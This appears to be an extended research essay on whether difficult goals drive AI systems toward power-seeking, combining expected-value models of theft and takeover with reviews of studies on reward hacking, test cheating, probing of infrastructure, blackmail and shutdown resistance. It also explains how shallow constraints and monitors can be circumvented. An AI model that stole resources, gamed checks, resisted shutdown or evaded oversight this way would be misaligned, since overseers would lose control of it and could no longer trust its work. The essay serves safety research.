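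Goal Pursuit can also be true and harmless. Thorstad, for example, hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people rob banks for money than hope to be paid, and almost nobody tries to rule the world, partly because most people wouldn't enjoy it. An argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit therefore has to address both whether agents would seek power and how far they would go to get it.

Claim 5 lies between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A system that stole a hospital's research budget would do real harm without threatening humanity. Claim 5 also applies to individual systems, so someone could reject Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and still have good reason to worry about a particular agent with a purchasing account.

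A common argument for the catastrophic claim is that developers will deploy *misaligned* systems, whose goals people did not intend or want. Thorstad replies that misalignment alone is not enough to support the claim, because a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to disempower humanity. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, a system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In *rapid swamping*, a system gives that harm some weight but values another goal so highly that achievable progress on that goal outweighs the harm.

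### Carlsmith's conditions

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith says that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. A system chooses between whole plans, so it might not seek power even if power would serve some part of what it wants. He therefore sets out conditions for a system to rationally choose harmful power-seeking. They apply to a world takeover and to smaller acts such as stealing computing power.

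Four conditions concern the system's agency:

1. It can make plans and compare them.
2. Its plans drive what it does in this case. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan for a theft without any such plan guiding its actions.
3. It sticks to a plan long enough to complete it.
4. The plans it considers include some that gain power. This requires knowing a good deal about its own situation, and a system could still overlook a plan it would have liked.

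Two concern what it wants:

5. It cares at least a little about some outcome in the world.
6. It cares about what happens far enough ahead to gain the power and then use it.

The last concerns its incentives:

7. Its best plan for gaining power looks better to it overall than its best plan without doing so.

Carlsmith explains the last condition with an employee who is deciding whether to hack into her company's payment system. One simple way to write her choice is that she goes ahead if

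p × S + (1 − p) × F − I > N

- N is how good her best honest option is, such as keeping her job.
- S is how good her life would be with the money.
- F is how good her life would be if she got caught. It is lower than N, and may be negative.
- p is her estimate of the chance of success.
- I is her inhibition, or how much she dislikes what she would have to do along the way.

Both of Thorstad's kinds of severe misalignment fit this formula. A system with catastrophic underweighting has a very low I, and one prone to rapid swamping has such a high S that an ordinary I makes no difference.

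The classic argument that an AI would take over relies on strong assumptions about the quantities in this formula. Carlsmith points out that the argument usually starts from a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. For such a system, p is close to 1, so it hardly matters how bad failure would be. The system can probably also find a route that it doesn't mind taking, which makes I small. It would then choose takeover even if S were only slightly greater than N. Carlsmith thinks such a system is worryingly plausible if progress is very fast. For a system that might fail, all five quantities matter, so we can conclude very little from the fact that power would be useful to it.

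### A bounded task and an open-ended one

Suppose an institute gives a system two weeks to search a library of a billion compounds for one that meets a written standard. Any compound that passes counts as full success. A small drug company gives a similar system five years to make the company grow as much as possible, and only about one plan in a billion would meet even the owners' minimum target. Each task takes about 30 bits, measured against random choice.

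| Condition | Two-week search | Five-year growth |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, and acts on its plans | Partly: a routine search may be enough | Very likely |
| Sticks to its plans | For two weeks | For years, while markets and staff change |
| Considers plans that gain power | Perhaps, if computing power runs short | Almost certainly, since budgets and contracts are part of the job |
| Cares about an outcome | Yes, if it aims at a compound that passes | Yes, if it aims at growth |
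| Looks far enough ahead | Only for power it can gain and use within days | Yes |
| Is satisfied with permitted plans | Yes, if they usually work | Less so, because more growth always counts |
| Gains from more power | Nothing once a compound passes | No fixed limit |
| Dislikes harmful steps | Depends on its training | Depends on its training |

The tasks are equally hard, but the systems differ most in how far ahead they look and how much more they could gain. To see how this affects incentives, suppose a passing compound is worth 100 points and permitted methods find one 90 per cent of the time, so N is 90. Stolen computing power would raise the chance to 95 per cent, but with a 10 per cent risk that somebody notices and ends the project with no points. Stealing is then worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 points, so the system does better by staying within the rules, even if it has no objection to theft.

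Now suppose permitted methods would also earn the growth system 90 points, and stolen computing power would double that. At the same risk, stealing has an expected value of 0.9 × 180 = 162 points, which is 72 more than permitted methods. Only an inhibition of more than 72 points would stop the system from stealing.

The bounded task looks less safe if the standard rises. If permitted methods work 20 per cent of the time and stolen computing power would raise that to 60 per cent, stealing is worth 54 points and not stealing is worth 20, so it takes an inhibition of 34 points to prevent the theft. A bounded goal is therefore enough to make theft unattractive only when permitted methods work well, which is less likely when the goal is hard.

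### Constraints

The most obvious thing that could stop a system from taking a harmful step is a constraint. Barnett and Gillen distinguish shallow constraints, which are easy to state but fail when a system searches for ways around them, from deep ones, which still serve their purpose under that search. Their example of a shallow constraint is a rule against killing people by recognisably murderous actions, which a determined murderer could easily get around. The legal definition of murder is deeper because it depends on outcome, intent and causal influence. Similarly, "don't manipulate this person" is a deeper constraint if it means checking whether the conversation made her beliefs less true.

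Training can produce a shallow constraint even when developers want a deep one. Barnett and Gillen imagine a system that learns to make money, tries to steal from bank accounts, and is penalised. It might learn to make money legally, or it might learn to make money by any means and, separately, to filter out actions that look like stealing. Both would produce the same behaviour in training. Later, the second kind of system could pay somebody else to steal, or alter itself to remove the filter. Barnett and Gillen compare the filter to a person's fear of heights, which people often try to overcome when it gets in the way of something they want.

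A harder goal weakens shallow constraints because it makes a system search for longer. Suppose a filter has an independent 99 per cent chance of blocking each harmful plan. A system that considers 10 harmful plans has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one that gets through. If it considers 500, the chance is over 99 per cent. With an easy goal, the system would usually find a permitted plan long before considering that many. Real loopholes aren't independent, so the figures are only illustrative, but a longer search probably does make the system more likely to find a harmful plan that gets through.

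A system can also lose a constraint because of something it learns during the task. Barnett and Gillen describe a puzzle-solving system that could cheat by hacking the program that checks its answers. Penalties in training might teach it that cheating is wrong, or might teach it, falsely, that hacking never works. In the second case, if it later found out that hacking does work, nothing would stop it from cheating. Hard research involves a lot of learning, which makes such discoveries more likely.

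These examples are hypothetical, and Barnett and Gillen don't claim that a lasting constraint is impossible. They also assume that the constraint isn't part of what the system is trying to achieve. If the system cares about not stealing, it has no reason to look for a disguised way to steal. A harder goal then puts pressure on the constraint only by increasing what the system would gain from breaking it, as with any competing goal.

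### Competing goals

The concern for other people that Thorstad describes works as a competing goal. A harder task could overcome it only if success can be worth enough to outweigh it. Suppose a system assigns 100 points to finding a compound and −150 to theft. Even if permitted methods never worked and theft always did, stealing would leave it at −50 points and doing nothing at 0. Making the task harder can't change this, because success is never worth more than 100. The growth system's goal has no such limit. If stealing enough computing power could increase the company's value tenfold, the gain might outweigh a dislike of theft that no smaller gain would.

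Developers can't measure these numbers directly, and a competing goal may cover less than they hope. For example, a system that cares about its users might care very little about the owners of a distant data centre. Even so, the calculation gives a reason to prefer tasks with a maximum score.

### Goals limited in time or scope

A time limit reduces the incentive to seek power by leaving too little time to use it. Carlsmith notes that a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might have no time to hack into more computers, however useful they would be. He expects many valuable tasks to be short enough that large-scale power-seeking wouldn't be worthwhile. He also sees no strong argument that systems with unlimited time horizons would be commercially useful.

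A harder goal weakens this protection if it is hard because the task is long, since a five-year project leaves plenty of time to gain power and then benefit from it. A goal that is hard because success is rare needn't weaken the protection, since the two-week search can still last two weeks.

Limits on scope are less reliable when a system can never be certain that it has finished. Bostrom's system that makes exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check its count. But if it is already 99.9 per cent sure of the count, taking over the world could remove at most 0.1 per cent of doubt. A 1 per cent risk of failing would outweigh that benefit if failure meant losing everything. The limit therefore discourages power-seeking that has a large downside, but not power-seeking that has almost none.

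Barnett and Gillen doubt that a system capable of hard science would have only limited goals. They expect training to produce a goal with many components, some more ambitious than others, and think it unlikely that all of them would stop motivating the system once the task was done. Carlsmith gives an example of how this might happen by accident, in which a system trained to be harmless comes to care about preventing harm in the distant future. Such a gap between the assigned task and the system's goals is a reason to check whether a system stops when its task is complete, but it doesn't show that the leftover components would usually be strong enough to justify the system taking a serious risk.

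### Accepting failure

A system that loses little by failing has less reason to take desperate measures. Developers can encourage this by giving credit for an honest report that the task can't be done, which raises N. But the harder the goal, the more this credit weakens the incentive to try. Suppose an honest report of failure earns 90 points and success earns 100. Trying first adds 9 points on average if the chance of success is 90 per cent, but only 2 if it is 20 per cent. A system that dislikes effort even slightly might then report failure without really trying. To prevent this, the developer would have to lower the credit, which would restore some of the incentive to cheat.

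Developers could also satisfy some of the system's other preferences. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that if a system wants a grader to give it a high score, developers could arrange that score, as long as they haven't caught the system behaving dangerously and arranging the score doesn't make it less useful. The system would then have something to lose by misbehaving. The difficulty of the assigned task matters less here, because the preference being satisfied is for something other than completing the task. But the method can't work on a system whose main aim is the hard outcome itself.

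### The risk of being stopped

Monitoring, access controls and the threat of shutdown reduce p. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes making systems risk-averse about resources, so that they prefer a small payment they are likely to receive to a large prize they might not win. It recommends constant absolute risk aversion, which in its usual form gives x units of resources a value of 1 − e^(−ax), where a sets how cautious the system is. The value never exceeds 1, however large x becomes.

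Suppose that, on a scale where no outcome is worth more than 1, a payment for cooperating is worth 0.95. If the system is 90 per cent sure of getting the payment, cooperation is worth about 0.86. A rebellion with an 80 per cent chance of success is worth at most 0.80, even if the prize is a galaxy. If the chance of success rises to 99 per cent, rebellion becomes the better choice. As Forethought says, the method would work for systems that think payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, but not for those almost certain to win.

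A harder goal weakens deterrence. If permitted methods have almost no chance of success and only success counts, the system loses very little when someone stops it. Hard tasks also require more capable systems, which may be better at avoiding detection. Barnett and Gillen expect escape to be incredibly difficult, but aren't sure it would be much harder than the research itself. They accept that logging and close monitoring make escape much harder while hindering the research only a little, mostly through false alarms.

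Carlsmith compares combining deterrence with good motives to the way societies prevent crime, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it's wrong. Neither has to be perfect if the other is strong enough. But he warns that people may come to rely on powerful AI systems to restrain one another, and that this protection could fail if the systems cooperated or all stopped obeying at once.

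### What moral understanding shows

People disagree about how strong a language model's objections to harmful steps are likely to be. Those who expect severe misalignment often cite simple systems that learned the wrong thing. Thorstad discusses one that was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick, so it stood that brick on end. Another learned to collect keys as well as to open chests, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far worse case, in which a system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them.

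Thorstad argues that language models are much less likely to make such mistakes, because they learn from vast amounts of text and show strong moral understanding. He draws on a 2023 paper by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini for this argument. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it answered that it would not, because its aim was to reduce suffering and save lives. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests.

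OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Thorstad calls it far from the best model. Its age barely weakens his point about understanding, since newer models can presumably explain the objection at least as well. Its age matters more for conclusions about what models do, because newer models often work for hours with tools and can come across harmful options that nobody has asked them about.

The answers are good evidence against Russell's story as a prediction about language models, because that story depends on a system taking its instructions far too literally. They are much weaker evidence about inhibition, because the question described the harmful plan in plain words and the model lost nothing by refusing. A more informative test would be whether a model rejects a less obvious harmful plan that it thought of itself, late in a long task, after the permitted methods have failed. Barnett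 and Gillen's money-making system could also answer Thorstad's question correctly, whether it had learned to make money legally or only to reject what looks like theft.

A more recent model illustrates the gap on a very small scale. GPT-OSS-20B, the model that moved around a grid, sometimes picked up keys that opened nothing. It still usually reached its goal, so this is far from the chest example, and nobody reports asking it whether useless keys were worth collecting. But it shows that training on a great deal of text doesn't remove every such habit.

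Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. Carlsmith accepts that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, but he thinks that learning human concepts early in training makes those concepts more likely to shape its motivations. By contrast, humans couldn't have evolved to care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it until recently. He adds that good behaviour in current models carries over fairly well to new situations, and that people who treat bad behaviour as evidence about alignment should treat good behaviour as evidence too. He was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote this, but was speaking for himself.

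He also thinks a system doesn't need to share all our values, or have long-term goals that we would be happy to see it pursue without limit, as long as it reliably refuses to seek power in harmful ways. But he accepts that a system with some long-term goal could still find a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are more pessimistic. In a reply to critics, they argue that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours, that instrumental convergence suggests these systems will seek power, and that alignment techniques have an uninspiring record so far. Thorstad cites an earlier paper of Goldstein's in support of language models. Tarsney, who defends a form of instrumental convergence, thinks it is unclear whether unwanted tendencies will be hard to remove. He argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs only the weaker claim that developers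 will find it hard to be very confident, before deployment, that they have removed them.

Testing can increase that confidence only up to a point. According to *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the central challenge is that developers can't safely and directly test whether a system would reject a real chance to take control, because the test would have to give it that chance. They can use simulated or lower-stakes chances instead, but then they have to assume that the system would behave the same way when the power was real and the gain much larger.

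## Testing the inference on current AI systems

One lower-stakes way to test a system is to offer it small forbidden advantages and see whether it takes more of them when its task gets harder. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested language models in a similar way, but most measured cheating, which often involves no gain in power.

### What a fair test needs

To find out whether difficulty makes power-seeking more likely, researchers have to make a task harder without changing the goal, the tools or the instructions. Suppose an agent steals a password during a hard task but not during an easy one. If only the hard task came with internet access, or with a prompt telling the agent to succeed at any cost, we can't tell whether the difficulty caused the theft.

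Sorting existing tasks by difficulty doesn't solve this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), for example, divides 89 computing tasks into easy, medium and hard, mostly by how long models took to solve them without cheating. But these tasks have different goals, so something other than difficulty could explain why a model cheats more on some of them.

In the production example, acquiring machines became the better choice only when the target was too high to reach by direct work. A test therefore also needs some tasks that permitted methods can complete and some that they can't, with a way to gain power that would help with the harder ones.

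Researchers also need to count power-gaining acts separately from other unwanted acts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating, roughly, as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Cheating is also power-seeking if the agent is trying to gain control over money, computers or people, or to make itself harder to stop. Suppose the cancer system finds a rival laboratory's unpublished results in a shared folder and copies a compound from them. It has cheated but gained no power. If it takes the rival's password, it can come back for other things, so it has gained some power too. If it asks for a larger budget and gets one, it has gained power without cheating.

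### Harder tasks with the same shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes close to a fair test of whether difficulty increases cheating. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek did four kinds of job, such as tracing a fault through a large log file. They had a command line and a Python interpreter but no network access. Each job had six steps, each with a standard and a hard version. The hard versions had two to ten times as much data, along with misleading extra files, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. An honest solution typically took 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one.

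Both versions allowed the same shortcuts, such as reading a file that happened to contain the answers or making up an intermediate result. The table gives, for six of the models, the percentage of runs in which each took a shortcut.

| Model | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
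| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The cheating rate rose for all thirteen models, and the average doubled from 4.6 to 9.2 per cent. This is good evidence that harder tasks lead to more cheating. Thaman also suggests that above some threshold of complexity, training no longer suppresses cheating in models that otherwise behave well. The evidence for a threshold is weaker, because it depends on small increases from zero that aren't statistically significant for individual models. A gradual rise from a very low rate would produce much the same results.

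The hard versions changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. In another of Thaman's experiments, models had to do several steps in a row. They rarely cheated on chains of one or two steps, cheated somewhat more on chains of three or four, and much more on chains of five, with little further change at six or seven. The fifth step is the first whose result a model can't check for itself, because the grader tests it against hidden data. Not knowing whether honest work has succeeded may therefore matter more than the length of the task.

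Training made a larger difference than difficulty did on any model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained the first mainly on examples and the second by reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of standard runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent, though the two training processes may have differed in other ways too. Protecting the grading files, checking each step and a few other measures together cut the overall rate of cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no loss of honest success.

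Some of the cheating may have come from misunderstanding the rules. The general instructions only told the models to complete the task with the tools provided. In 72 per cent of the cheating episodes with visible reasoning, the model gave an explicit reason for the shortcut, often treating it as an efficient way to work. A model that doesn't realise something is forbidden might still respect a clear prohibition.

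Thaman's six categories of cheating don't include gaining lasting control over anything, and the agents had little power to gain without network access. Researchers could easily add an opportunity to gain such control, but measuring how often agents take it could be expensive if they rarely do. If agents gained power in 1 per cent of standard runs and 2 per cent of hard ones, researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At Thaman's cost of $5 to $50 per run, those 4,600 runs would cost $23,000 to $230,000 for each model.

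*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at five levels of difficulty. It made three puzzles harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more times. At every level, a model could cheat by reading a hidden solution or exploiting a bug in the game. For most models and puzzles, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination had only ten runs, so the individual rates are rough, but a steady rise across five levels is less likely to be due to chance than a difference between two levels.

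In another experiment, the researchers told some models that their existence depended on winning and that they would be replaced if they failed. This made little difference to how often the models cheated, though Claude and Gemini cheated less. A model that wanted to survive and believed the threat would have had more reason to cheat. The result is some evidence that the models do not strongly want to survive, although they may not have believed the threat.

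### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat when they can't succeed honestly. The researchers changed the tests for programming problems to contradict the written specification and told the models to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by disobeying. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time when one expected result was wrong, and 54 per cent of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it cheated only 2.9 per cent of the time.

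Stricter instructions reduced cheating, though much less on the software projects than on short problems. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent under instructions to stop and explain any faulty test. On the software projects, the stricter wording reduced its cheating from 66 to 54 per cent.

Letting the model hand the task to a person worked better there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This fits the idea that a system has less reason to cheat when it has an acceptable way to report failure. But reporting a problem also ended the run, so the models had fewer chances to cheat.

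None of ImpossibleBench's tasks has an honest solution, so it doesn't show how cheating changes as tasks get gradually harder. Its closest comparison is between one attempt and several. Average cheating on the contradictory software tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent when models could try again after a failure. The models tested date from 2025, and their cheating rates varied too much for us to assume that current models would cheat at the same rates.

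In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open models for the effect of repeated failure. They had each model write short stories, none involving cheating, about everyday tasks going well or badly. The difference between the model's average internal activations for the two kinds of story gives a direction, which they call "task badness".

In one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, the activations moved further in this direction as failed attempts accumulated. On ImpossibleBench tasks, the component in this direction rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the activations' total size over the ten turns before the model first cheated. It barely changed in runs where the model didn't cheat.

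Altering the activations also changed how often Qwen cheated. On a task where it normally cheated 97 per cent of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of task badness reduced this to 39 per cent. On another task, adding task badness raised the rate from 41 to 87 per cent. Moderate changes didn't affect how often Qwen recognised that the tests were impossible, but they did affect how long it kept trying honest fixes. Subtracting a larger amount eliminated the cheating, but Qwen then often reported that failed tests had passed.

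This suggests that failure can lead to cheating without the kind of comparison in Carlsmith's formula, where a system cheats if it expects to gain from it. Repeated failure may just make a model abandon honest methods sooner. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a model that keeps failing also has good reason to expect that honest methods won't work. The pattern also differed between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in honest failures as in runs with cheating. Even in Qwen, most runs without cheating reached the level at which other runs turned to cheating, so a high reading doesn't mean the model is about to cheat.

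### Cheating on long tasks and seeking access

A model's cheating can also make its capabilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended heavily on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

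| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The model cheated in every run of several informative long tasks, so leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for those tasks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes cheating in some apparently successful runs of very long tasks. This suggests that cheating is common when tasks are long, but METR didn't compare easier and harder versions of the same task. It also notes that the prompts may affect how often a model cheats.

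The estimates also show why the definition of the goal matters. GPT-5.6 Sol could get a passing score on much longer tasks than it could solve as intended, so someone who treated the score as the goal would overestimate how reliably the model does what its users want.

METR mentions systematic power-seeking as a separate tendency, more concerning than the cheating and concealment it observed. It found the visible misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, since OpenAI had detected and reported it and would probably also detect power-seeking. But METR says it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less visibly, because they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

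The boundary between cheating and power-seeking is less clear in cybersecurity tests, where agents may try to get into systems outside the task. AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear relationship between capability and the rate of cheating. A configuration mistake made one test impossible, and the model tried so persistently to reach the institute's own infrastructure that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. This was small-scale power-seeking, but a single case can't show that the impossible task caused it.

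After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, though some sought shared infrastructure or credentials. When an agent seeks access in order to cheat, the access is an instrumental goal, so researchers should count the act as both cheating and instrumental goal-seeking.

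Roth and colleagues separated two such acts in a set of two-player games. On average, the twelve models they tested read their opponent's private instructions in 17.5 per cent of runs but tried to alter what the opponent was told in only 3.8 per cent. Reading the instructions only gives a model information, while altering them could give it some control over another agent. Seven of the models never tried to alter them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to in 31.4 per cent of runs. Counts like these could help answer whether hard goals lead to power-seeking, but Roth and colleagues didn't report how they changed with the difficulty of the game.

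### Whether current models resist shutdown

Resisting shutdown is a form of power-seeking. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out an argument from such behaviour to existential risk in three steps:

1. Some leading current systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems probably will too.
3. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe.

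He thinks that critics are unlikely to dispute the first two steps, but that the evidence doesn't support the third. One well-known example for the first step is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The most comprehensive study Thorstad discusses is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who had thirteen models solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

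Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when the instruction made clear that the models should comply even if this interrupted the task, and fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over everything else.

Thorstad gives four reasons why this doesn't establish the third step. The task involved no significant harm, let alone a catastrophe. The evidence comes from one study of one task. Most of the resistance that remained after the instructions came from one model. And researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Telling the models that the shutdown was to replace them with a more capable system had the same effect.

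These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from the study, but they matter less to someone who wants to know whether an ordinary agent might resist being stopped. The third reason applies only when the models have been told to comply. Without that instruction, three of the thirteen models resisted almost every time, so an operator shouldn't assume that an agent will prioritize a shutdown notice over its task.

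The DeepMind result also suggests that the models resisted because they were trying to finish the task and were unsure which instruction took priority. If they had valued their own survival, they should have resisted more strongly on hearing that they would be replaced. Avoiding shutdown to finish a task still fits instrumental convergence, but a clear explanation was enough to stop it, which suggests that the incentive was weak in this case.

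Schlatter and colleagues didn't set out to test whether harder tasks increase resistance to shutdown, but their experiment could be adapted to do so by varying the difficulty of the maths problems while keeping the shutdown notice the same. That would be closer to a fair test, although the hard problems should be ones that models are more likely to solve with more time, because otherwise staying on wouldn't help them.

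### Whether failures on hard tasks have a consistent aim

The experiments on cheating suggest that difficulty can push models towards a particular unintended outcome, a passing score. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures on complex tasks are more likely to be inconsistent. If so, a system that fails at a hard task may behave unpredictably rather than persistently pursue an unwanted goal such as gaining power.

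They ran models on the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* measures how far the average result is from the correct one. *Variance* measures how much the results differ between runs. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

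Suppose a model's code passes a test in 3 of 10 runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.3. The squared bias is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The total error is their sum, 0.70, so error-incoherence is 0.21/0.70 = 0.30. With a single test scored this way, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, as long as the model fails at least once.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. Error-incoherence was higher on questions and tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. These tend to be harder, but difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

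Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

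These results count against the idea that a model that can do harder tasks must also have a more consistent aim when it fails. They therefore weaken claim 2 somewhat, although that claim is about systems that do hard tasks reliably, and the results are about how models fail.

In a blog summary, Hägele and colleagues wrote that failures on harder tasks become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". Critics objected to drawing conclusions about misalignment from their measure of incoherence. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by the LessWrong writer RobertM, argues that the paper and its publicity switch between a technical definition of "incoherence" and the word's ordinary meaning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct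 failure modes* argues that a single number doesn't distinguish between failures with different causes and remedies.

In a comment on RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors accepted part of the criticism. The author said that "coherence" had caused confusion and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The paper hadn't studied whether the errors within a single run were related to each other. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications.

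The distinction between one run and many matters for power-seeking. Suppose an agent completes its task honestly in nine runs out of ten, but spends the tenth carefully stealing computing power for a week. If we count the theft as the only error, 90 per cent of the error is variance, so the agent's failures score as highly incoherent on the measure. Yet the agent may have pursued the theft very consistently within that run, and one such run may be enough to cause serious harm.

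Bias doesn't necessarily indicate a wrong goal either. A model that fails the same test every time has an error-incoherence of 0, whether it is pursuing a different goal or just doesn't know how to pass. The measure can also miss power-seeking that helps a system complete its task. If the cancer system steals money and finds a treatment, its score on the task contains no error.

Hägele and colleagues don't think their tasks involved a meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. This is another limit of their study, and it helps to reconcile their findings with the evidence on cheating. Where such a gap exists, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests when people want working code may learn to aim consistently at passing. Hägele and colleagues therefore think their results make research on reward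 hacking and badly specified goals more important.

### How the studies bear on the five claims

None of these studies both varied difficulty and measured how often systems gained power. They are most informative about parts of claim 5, such as whether a system follows its rules under pressure. They don't directly test claim 4, because a system's behavior in an experiment doesn't show which plan would have been best for its goal.

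| Study | Did it vary difficulty? | What the systems did | Power-seeking or rule-breaking? | Relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Yes, two versions of each step | Took more shortcuts on harder versions | Rule-breaking, though the rules weren't always explicit | 5 |
| Roth and colleagues | Yes, five levels in three puzzles | Mostly cheated more as puzzles got harder; some tried to influence opponents in other games | Mostly rule-breaking; influencing an opponent is closer to power-seeking | 5 |
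| Zhong and colleagues | No, all the altered tasks were impossible | Often passed tests by disobeying the specification | Rule-breaking | 3 and 5 |
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues | Partly, with solvable and impossible tasks | Qwen cheated more or less often when researchers altered its activations | Rule-breaking | 5 |
| METR | Tasks varied in length, but were different tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough to make its time horizon unclear | Rule-breaking and concealment | 2 and 5 |
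| AISI | No controlled comparison | Every model tried to cheat; one tried to reach AISI's infrastructure | Mostly rule-breaking; seeking access was also power-seeking | 3 and 5 |
| Schlatter and colleagues, as Thorstad describes | No | Three models usually avoided shutdown until given clearer instructions | Power-seeking in a limited sense | 5 |
| Hägele and colleagues | Yes, mostly by comparing different questions | Made less consistent errors when they reasoned or acted for longer | Neither; the study measured errors | 2 and 5 |
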